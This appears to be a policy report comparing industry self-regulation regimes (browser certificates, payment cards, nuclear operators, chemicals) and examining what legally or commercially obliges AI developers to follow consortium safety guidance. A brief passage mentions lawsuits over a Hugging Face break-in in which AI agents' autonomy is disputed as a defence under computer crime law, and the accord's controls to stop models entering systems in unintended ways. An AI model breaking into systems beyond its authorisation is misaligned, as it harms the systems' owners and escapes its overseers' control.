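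Apple's actions between the votes probably explain much of this change. In February 2020, five months after losing the first vote, Apple announced that it would impose the 398-day limit anyway. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) told customers that Safari would not trust longer certificates issued from that September. Few websites can do without visitors who use iPhones, so 398 days became the limit for all publicly trusted certificates, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. By the second vote, issuers had learned that voting against a limit would not stop Apple from imposing it.

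Renewal had also become easier. More websites now renew their certificates automatically, and issuers sell software that does it. A site needs about eight certificates a year under a 47-day limit, so few sites will want to renew by hand. The votes can't show how much of the change came from better software and how much from Apple's threat.

The Forum still gave issuers some influence over the timing. Apple's first draft, in October 2024, would have set a 45-day limit in 2027, while the final rule reaches 47 days in March 2029. The first step, to 200 days, took effect in March 2026. SSL.com switched to 198-day certificates four days early, according to an update to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. Through the Forum, issuers can negotiate rules that browser makers could impose by themselves, and they get more warning and a slower timetable by taking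 part.

### Payment cards: fines without constant checking

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets rules for how companies protect card details. The card networks first published it in December 2004 and in 2006 founded a council to maintain it. A chain of contracts requires shops to follow the standard.

1. A network such as Visa requires the banks that handle card payments to make their customers follow the standard.
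2. The bank puts that duty in its contract with the shop.
3. A large shop hires an approved assessor each year. A small one usually fills in a questionnaire.
4. If thieves steal card details, the network can charge the bank, and the bank can recover the money from the shop.

After a 2010 data breach at the American shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's two banks, which passed the charge on to Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to recover the money.

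Penalties got companies to take the standard seriously. In late 2006 Visa threatened banks with fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not shown that it complied. By the end of 2007 more than three-quarters of the largest US merchants had shown compliance.

Companies found it harder to stay compliant than to pass the assessment. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported in 2015 that fewer than three in ten were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. When it later checked companies partway between annual assessments, the share that met every requirement was 55 percent in 2016, 28 percent in 2019 and 43 percent in 2020. The measure is strict, because a company fails if it misses one control out of several hundred, and Verizon's customers may not be typical. But the swings suggest that many companies prepare for the assessment and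 then don't maintain their compliance.

Several companies suffered large thefts of card data soon after passing a security assessment. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed in April 2008, and that year criminals stole the details of up to 130 million cards. Target's chief executive said that assessors had certified the retailer in September 2013, two months before thieves began copying 40 million card numbers at its tills.

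Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had been fully compliant at the time, and Verizon reported the same in 2015 for the breaches it had investigated. This is only limited evidence that the standard works, because even in the best of the years above, almost 45 percent of companies failed the check. Many breached companies would therefore have been non-compliant whether or not the standard prevents theft. Investigators also search harder for faults after a breach than an assessor does before one, and the company being assessed pays the assessor.

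The networks have also been more reluctant to cut off important customers. In 2005 Visa and American Express announced that they would cut off CardSystems, a payment processor whose breach had exposed up to 40 million cards, and the company was sold within months. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies for only a few weeks, and Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to compensate the banks that had issued Visa cards. Target kept accepting cards throughout. Cutting off a national retailer would hurt millions of shoppers and cost the networks fees, so the largest companies have no reason to fear more than a fine.

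### Nuclear operators and shared fate

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident anywhere could have closed every plant in the country. Federal law also requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the reactor's own insurance, and today each can owe more than $150 million per reactor.

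INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors work at other plants, so they know what good practice looks like and where a badly run plant is likely to cut corners. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO has a staff of 300, with about 60 more people on loan from the industry. The inspection team's report is confidential, and the plant gets a numerical rating.

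INPO gives its ratings to chief executives and discusses the results at a private meeting they must attend. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes the chairman of American Electric Power as saying he always knew what was going on at the company's one nuclear plant but was less sure about its coal plants.

Plants also have money at stake. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the industry's own insurer considers the rating when it sets a reactor's insurance costs. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they fixed particular problems.

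INPO's members disagree with some researchers about why this works. Executives told Claims Journal that they credited peer pressure and their own involvement rather than federal power. Rees gave more weight to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that INPO had twice shown its findings to the NRC. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and ordered one shutdown.

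What happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure and regulation both mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without enough effect. The NRC ordered the plant to close in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO's president sent the owner's directors a scathing letter about the company's management. The letter helped to remove the company's chief executive and president, who both left soon afterwards.

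INPO's methods also fail to catch some problems. In 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant for years without catching the damage.

INPO's effect on nuclear safety is hard to measure because every US operator belongs to it, so there is no comparison group. American plants became much more reliable after 1980, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and owners had strong financial reasons to avoid shutdowns.

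An attempt to copy INPO in offshore drilling shows how much the model depends on its setting. NEI Nuclear Notes' *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model* (2011) reported that a presidential commission recommended a similar body for the industry after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. According to Claims Journal, the body was meant to add to strong federal regulation, not replace it. The commission wanted it to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but the Institute itself set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. Oil companies also compete for the same leases and customers, whereas nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and so had little to lose by sharing what they knew.

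### Responsible Care: rules without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed it favourably, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. The industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership.

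The programme had ten principles and six codes, covering subjects such as pollution, worker safety and transport. Companies had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but they set their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a firm could satisfy this by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

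King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. Their sample covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members in the years after the programme began.

King and Lenox first had to make releases of different chemicals comparable. US law sets the size at which a company must report an accidental spill, from one pound for arsenic to 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. They divided each release by that threshold. A plant that released two pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol would score 2 ÷ 1 + 10,000 ÷ 5,000 = 4.

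They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and product type. A plant that polluted more than that counted as dirty for its kind. They compared how much members and non-members improved each year, allowing for differences in size, product and how well known the firms were.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. They had also polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, which would fit with some having joined to hide a poor record. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each firm or plant with itself over time, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, that test could measure the effect of membership only in companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Careful members may also have reported their pollution more fully, making them look dirtier than they were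 relative to non-members. The safest conclusion, which King and Lenox stress, is that there was no evidence of members improving faster.

Later studies found a more mixed record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. But their *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership reduced accidents, by 2.99 a year per 100 plants using one method and by 0.66 using another.

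These findings are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A company has its own reasons to use what it learns from the programme about preventing explosions.

### What compulsory audits changed

Outsiders had doubts about the programme from the start. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced visits by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to answer.

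In 2002 the association approved compulsory outside certification, which members had to get from 2005 and renew every three years. King saw this as a response to the study. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he praised the industry for introducing outside checks and a system for disciplining firms, and thought the changes had begun to help.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the audits began and found no discernible effect on pollution. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents.

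| Study | Years | Plants | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Did members cut pollution faster? | No, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Did membership change pollution? | Up 15.9% compared with similar plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Did membership change accidents? | Fewer accidents |
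| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Did audits cut pollution? | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Did audits cut accidents? | No significant effect |

The audits may have made little difference because auditors certified that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, and even a company with an excellent system can set a modest target. There may also have been little room to reduce accidents further, since members had already improved and other firms had caught up. A finding of no average effect doesn't rule out a small effect, or a larger one at some plants.

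Membership also brought a benefit unrelated to performance. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members' plants had fewer planned government safety inspections. That might be reasonable if the safety programme is good, but if it is weak, members can end up without close checks from either the programme or the government.

### Which conditions matter

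King's essay lists three conditions for effective self-regulation: penalties, impartial checking and a forum where members can change the rules. The four cases support the first two more clearly than the third, and suggest other conditions. The table pairs each condition with a case that lacked it.

| Condition | Where it was present | What happened where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can take away something the company needs, and does | Browser makers and Entrust | Responsible Care never expelled a member, and members improved no faster than others |
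| Others can see a breach without waiting for the company to report it | Public certificate logs | Many firms that passed a card-security assessment fell out of compliance before the next one |
| The rule states a result that a company can miss | Five days to revoke, 47 days to expiry | Audits of Responsible Care's management systems had no discernible effect on pollution |
| Whoever enforces the rule suffers if it fails | Nuclear operators share the cost of an accident | The chemical association could protect its members by improving their image |
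| The punishment spares the company's customers | Entrust's old certificates kept working | Card networks fined large companies but did not cut them off for long |

Four cases can't prove that this list of conditions is right. The conditions tend to occur together, and Responsible Care lacked most of them, so its failure can't show which mattered most. The audits provide the clearest test because they changed one condition and left most of the others unchanged.

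A forum for members seems useful but not essential, since issuers rejected the 398-day limit and still had to accept it a year later. Rules can also be enforceable when industry executives are in charge. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its board consists of utility executives, much as the chemical association's board consisted of chemical executives. But INPO's directors could lose their own plants if a competitor's reactor melted down, and they had a regulator to turn to when persuasion failed.

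Fear of disasters helps to explain why these bodies exist, but it doesn't fully explain why some can enforce their rules. The CA/Browser Forum adopted its basic rules in 2011, soon after hackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created a false certificate for Google, and Nash finds that trade associations adopt environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts. But the programme that followed Bhopal was much weaker than the one that followed Three Mile Island, although Bhopal killed far more people. Fear also fades, while a browser maker's list of trusted issuers remains in use after a scandal is forgotten.

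The threat of government action is a stronger rival explanation. It probably accounts for a good part of INPO's success, and perhaps for much of the chemical industry's progress. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half between 1987 and 1996. Firms outside Responsible Care improved at least as fast as its members, and both groups faced the same regulators and had to publish their emissions under federal law. Government pressure is not always necessary, though. Google stopped trusting Entrust, and Visa billed Genesco's banks, without a regulator telling them to. Google and Visa could act alone because certificate issuers and shops could not do business without them.

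## What obliges AI companies to follow consortium output today?

No law or government agreement in force in December 2026 requires an AI company to follow a consortium's safety document. California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires large developers to publish how they take account of industry-consensus best practices and then to follow what they publish. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties, and its signatories are setting their own standards for safety controls. Some customers and insurers now attach conditions to AI, but few of those conditions come from consortium documents.

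### Laws that refer to industry practice

Three sets of rules for developers of the most capable models come near to consortium work. None of them appears to name a consortium. (California's rules on origin data for pictures and video, which C2PA's specification would fit, are separate.)

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
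| Possible opening for consortium work | "Industry-consensus best practices" | Closely follows California | "State-of-the-art" methods |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

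The law doesn't say which practices those are. The Frontier Model Forum's briefs are obvious candidates, because the Forum's members include many of the companies the law covers. But the law only requires companies to describe their approach, so a company could mention the briefs and explain why it does something else.

A consortium's advice gains legal force once a company copies it into its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release, as the Forum's cyber report describes. If it skips the last test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The company can also change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a penalty gives a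 cautious legal department good reason to copy as little of the advice as possible.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. A more precise shared standard would have left less room for that argument, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to adopt one.

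New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The amended law drops the ban and largely follows California's list of subjects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

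The European rules put more pressure on companies. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do that. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the gravest risks. Under the Act, companies "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they comply until formal European standards exist. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other adequate way that it meets the Act's requirements.

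Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The safety chapter's glossary defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The Forum's briefs could be evidence of that, since they record what six large developers agree on. But the chapter often requires state-of-the-art methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a company that does what its competitors do may still not comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August, and there is no public record of a fine for breaking these duties.

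Consortium work could also reach the law through a formal standard. In his June testimony, Meserole said the Forum was contributing to standards efforts and cited an INCITS project called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS is a US committee for information technology standards. If it finishes the project, California developers would have to explain how they approach the result, because it would be a national standard. Standards committees also have to admit a wider range of interests than the Forum does, which would make the text easier to defend as a public rule.

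### What a court could do with a guide

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. A judge or jury may know little about testing AI models, so both sides will look for documents that show what a careful developer does. The person suing can use a Forum recommendation as evidence of carelessness if the developer skipped the recommended test, and the developer can use it in its defence if it ran the test.

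US courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it as sufficient. In the best-known case, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Most tugs had no working radios either, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable in 1932 because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that followed every Forum brief could still be held liable if a court found that the briefs omitted such a precaution.

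Some states have made the defence more predictable. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that protects a company from certain claims after a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The law names several, including the Center for Internet Security's controls and, when combined with another framework, the card industry's PCI DSS. Texas has a similar provision for AI in a law that took effect in January 2026. The provision names NIST's guidance on generative AI and accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework for managing AI risk. CoSAI or the Forum could try to qualify under that wording, but neither has tested it in court.

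A company can also create an obligation by advertising that it follows a code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled people about tracking them in Apple's Safari browser. The commission also accused Google of falsely claiming to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry consortium. The commission could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order that forbade such misstatements. SB 53 similarly bans large developers from making materially false statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. A company can avoid this kind of obligation by endorsing a consortium's document without promising to follow it.

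Consortia have legal reasons for caution too. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court held the American Association of Blood Banks partly liable to a man who had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the association was advising against a test that might have screened out the blood. The ruling depended on the association's great influence over blood banks, and other courts have been less willing to hold standard-setters liable. Still, lawyers might understandably prefer that a consortium publish "preliminary" descriptions rather than firm rules.

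The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in could show how much weight courts give to this material. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and cites SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. California's suit also invites a comparison between OpenAI's safeguards and those of other developers. There is no public record yet of a US court relying on an AI consortium's guide to decide what reasonable care required.

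### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. According to a report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), the accord has four layers of control. Each company sets up internal controls to stop its models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways, and a team to run those controls and fix problems. An outside auditor or evaluator checks how well the controls work, and an independent board committee makes sure the company deals with the findings.

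President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no enforcement mechanism, and it had no deadlines until the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. Stan lists five from the White House's statement.

| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much power the team will have |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must be finished |
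| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether it happens, since companies only "will aim" to hold it |

The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling them "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The six companies could set six different minimums. As with the chemical industry's audits, a company could pass by setting itself a weak standard.

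Consortium work may contribute to the standards, though there is little evidence of this. The Beijing report says the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and industry norms, and four of the six already do that in the Forum. The Forum's reports on testing models and on outside assessments cover much of what an auditor would need. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Forum. The Jerusalem Post and The News International do not mention this in their accounts of the same meeting, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. If true, the Forum would be speaking to the government for Nvidia and SpaceX, which were not among the six members it listed in June.

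The task force could still produce firmer obligations. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It has a working group on the accord and is building a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. In November it discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, though EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes only possible approaches and no adopted rule.

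It is also unclear who in government would check the companies' work. The cybersecurity agency CISA has no visible role in the White House AI task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

Some of the government's expectations of AI companies are secret. Newsday reported that an executive order in June created a process for AI companies to voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models. Its framework is confidential, and advocacy groups asked the president for its release in a letter sent on 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). While the framework remains confidential, customers can't write it into contracts and consortia can't easily align their guides with it.

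Companies still can't safely ignore the White House. The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline showed that officials can hurt a company badly without relying on any safety standard. That power may well make companies keep their promises under the accord, but its use depends on what officials want at the time.

Earlier promises to the White House had a more direct effect on consortia. In July 2023 seven companies pledged to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. The White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had signed the wider set of commitments, which fifteen companies had already made. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order in January 2025. The Forum continued because it didn't depend on the order, but after that no official had much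 interest in checking whether the companies had kept their commitments.

### Customers, insurers and hosts

A large buyer can require its suppliers to follow a voluntary document without any new law. The US government is one of the largest buyers, but there is no public sign of a federal rule that makes suppliers follow CoSAI's guides or get a grade from MLCommons. The government's best-known condition for buying language models comes from an order of July 2025, which tells agencies to buy only models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

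Private buyers have gone a little further. Microsoft requires some suppliers whose AI systems it considers sensitive to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard. That standard comes from ISO, though, not from an AI consortium. Buyers probably find it easier to require because auditors already issue certificates for it.

Insurance is one of the few areas where companies have a financial reason to follow consortium work. AIUC, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, arranges insurance for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard draws on OWASP's list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS, among other sources, so a company that wants this insurance has to address many of the threats they list. The voice software company ElevenLabs was an early customer. The market is still very small, and a company can operate without the insurance.

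Most of the insurance industry has so far taken the simpler approach of excluding claims about generative AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to do this in general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. A company with such an exclusion has some reason to be careful, because it must pay for its own mistakes, but the exclusion doesn't specify which precautions to take. Insurers also need years of claims data to learn which precautions work, and until they have it, they can't confidently offer a discount for following a particular guide.

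Cloud providers already make safeguards a condition of some benefits. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI models produce, but those who build their own products on the models must use safety measures that Microsoft specifies. A similar clause could refer to CoSAI's guide to securing agents. There is no clear public example of such a clause, even though Amazon, Google and Microsoft all support CoSAI and sell much of the world's cloud computing.

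Model hubs could require signatures or a security check before they host a model, but no major hub is known to require publishers to follow a consortium's safety guide. A hub that did this alone would risk losing publishers to competitors.

### Does self-regulation delay law or prepare it?

Defenders of voluntary bodies argue that law is too slow for this technology. A legislature may take years to fix an outdated statute, while a consortium can withdraw an outdated brief in a week. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. The Forum published its jailbreak scale five months after the Fable 5 dispute. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report.

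They can also point to laws that used industry's work. According to SB 53's legislative findings, major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks an industry best practice, and the law then made them compulsory. Nevada has required businesses that accept payment cards to comply with PCI DSS since 2010. After Congress created OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, in 1970, the agency adopted hundreds of existing industry standards within months, far more than it could likely have written itself in that time.

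OSHA's experience also supports the critics, since it shows that a legislature copying industry text copies the flaws too. Private committees had written many of the agency's standards as advice, and some were trivial or out of date. Employers resented being fined for breaking them, and in 1978 OSHA revoked hundreds of provisions.

SB 53 partly avoids this problem by using numbers in its definition of a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But it lets each developer choose the capability thresholds that would show a model poses such a risk. The Forum has not settled what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, so developers have no agreed industry definition to use when setting those thresholds.

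Critics mainly fear that voluntary promises give politicians a reason to do nothing. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes, and reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Both statements seem inconsistent with a plan to avoid regulation altogether, but neither commits anyone to a date.

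The AI industry has both supported and resisted state safety laws. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with the federal government. This would have spared companies duplicate rules, but it would also have let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety bill, a few weeks later. In New York, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz chose the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

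Consortia lobby less than their members do. Meserole told Congress that the Forum has a policy against lobbying and that he would not advocate specific measures. In the same testimony, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". The advice is reasonable, and it would also protect the Forum's own channel from a public competitor.

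Online privacy is the strongest historical case for the critics. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that it did not yet need to pass a general privacy law, because companies were making progress on their own. A year later the commission recommended legislation, while also praising a new code from the Network Advertising Initiative. The commission's next chairman dropped the recommendation in 2001, and 25 years later Congress had still not passed such a law. The advertising code was one reason, because it let opponents of a law argue that the problem was already being solved. Businesses also lobbied hard, and the attacks of September 2001 changed Congress's priorities.

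The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in 2000 that companies may cut pollution voluntarily to head off a law, and that the public can still benefit if the cuts are real and cheaper than regulation. They found that toxic emissions fell faster in US states with more members of environmental groups, where the threat of regulation was presumably greater. On this view, a voluntary promise is worth most while a law remains a serious possibility. Many of the AI companies' promises similarly came shortly before a summit or after pressure from the White House. It is harder to tell whether their promises have led to real changes, because most safety testing has no public register like the one for emissions.
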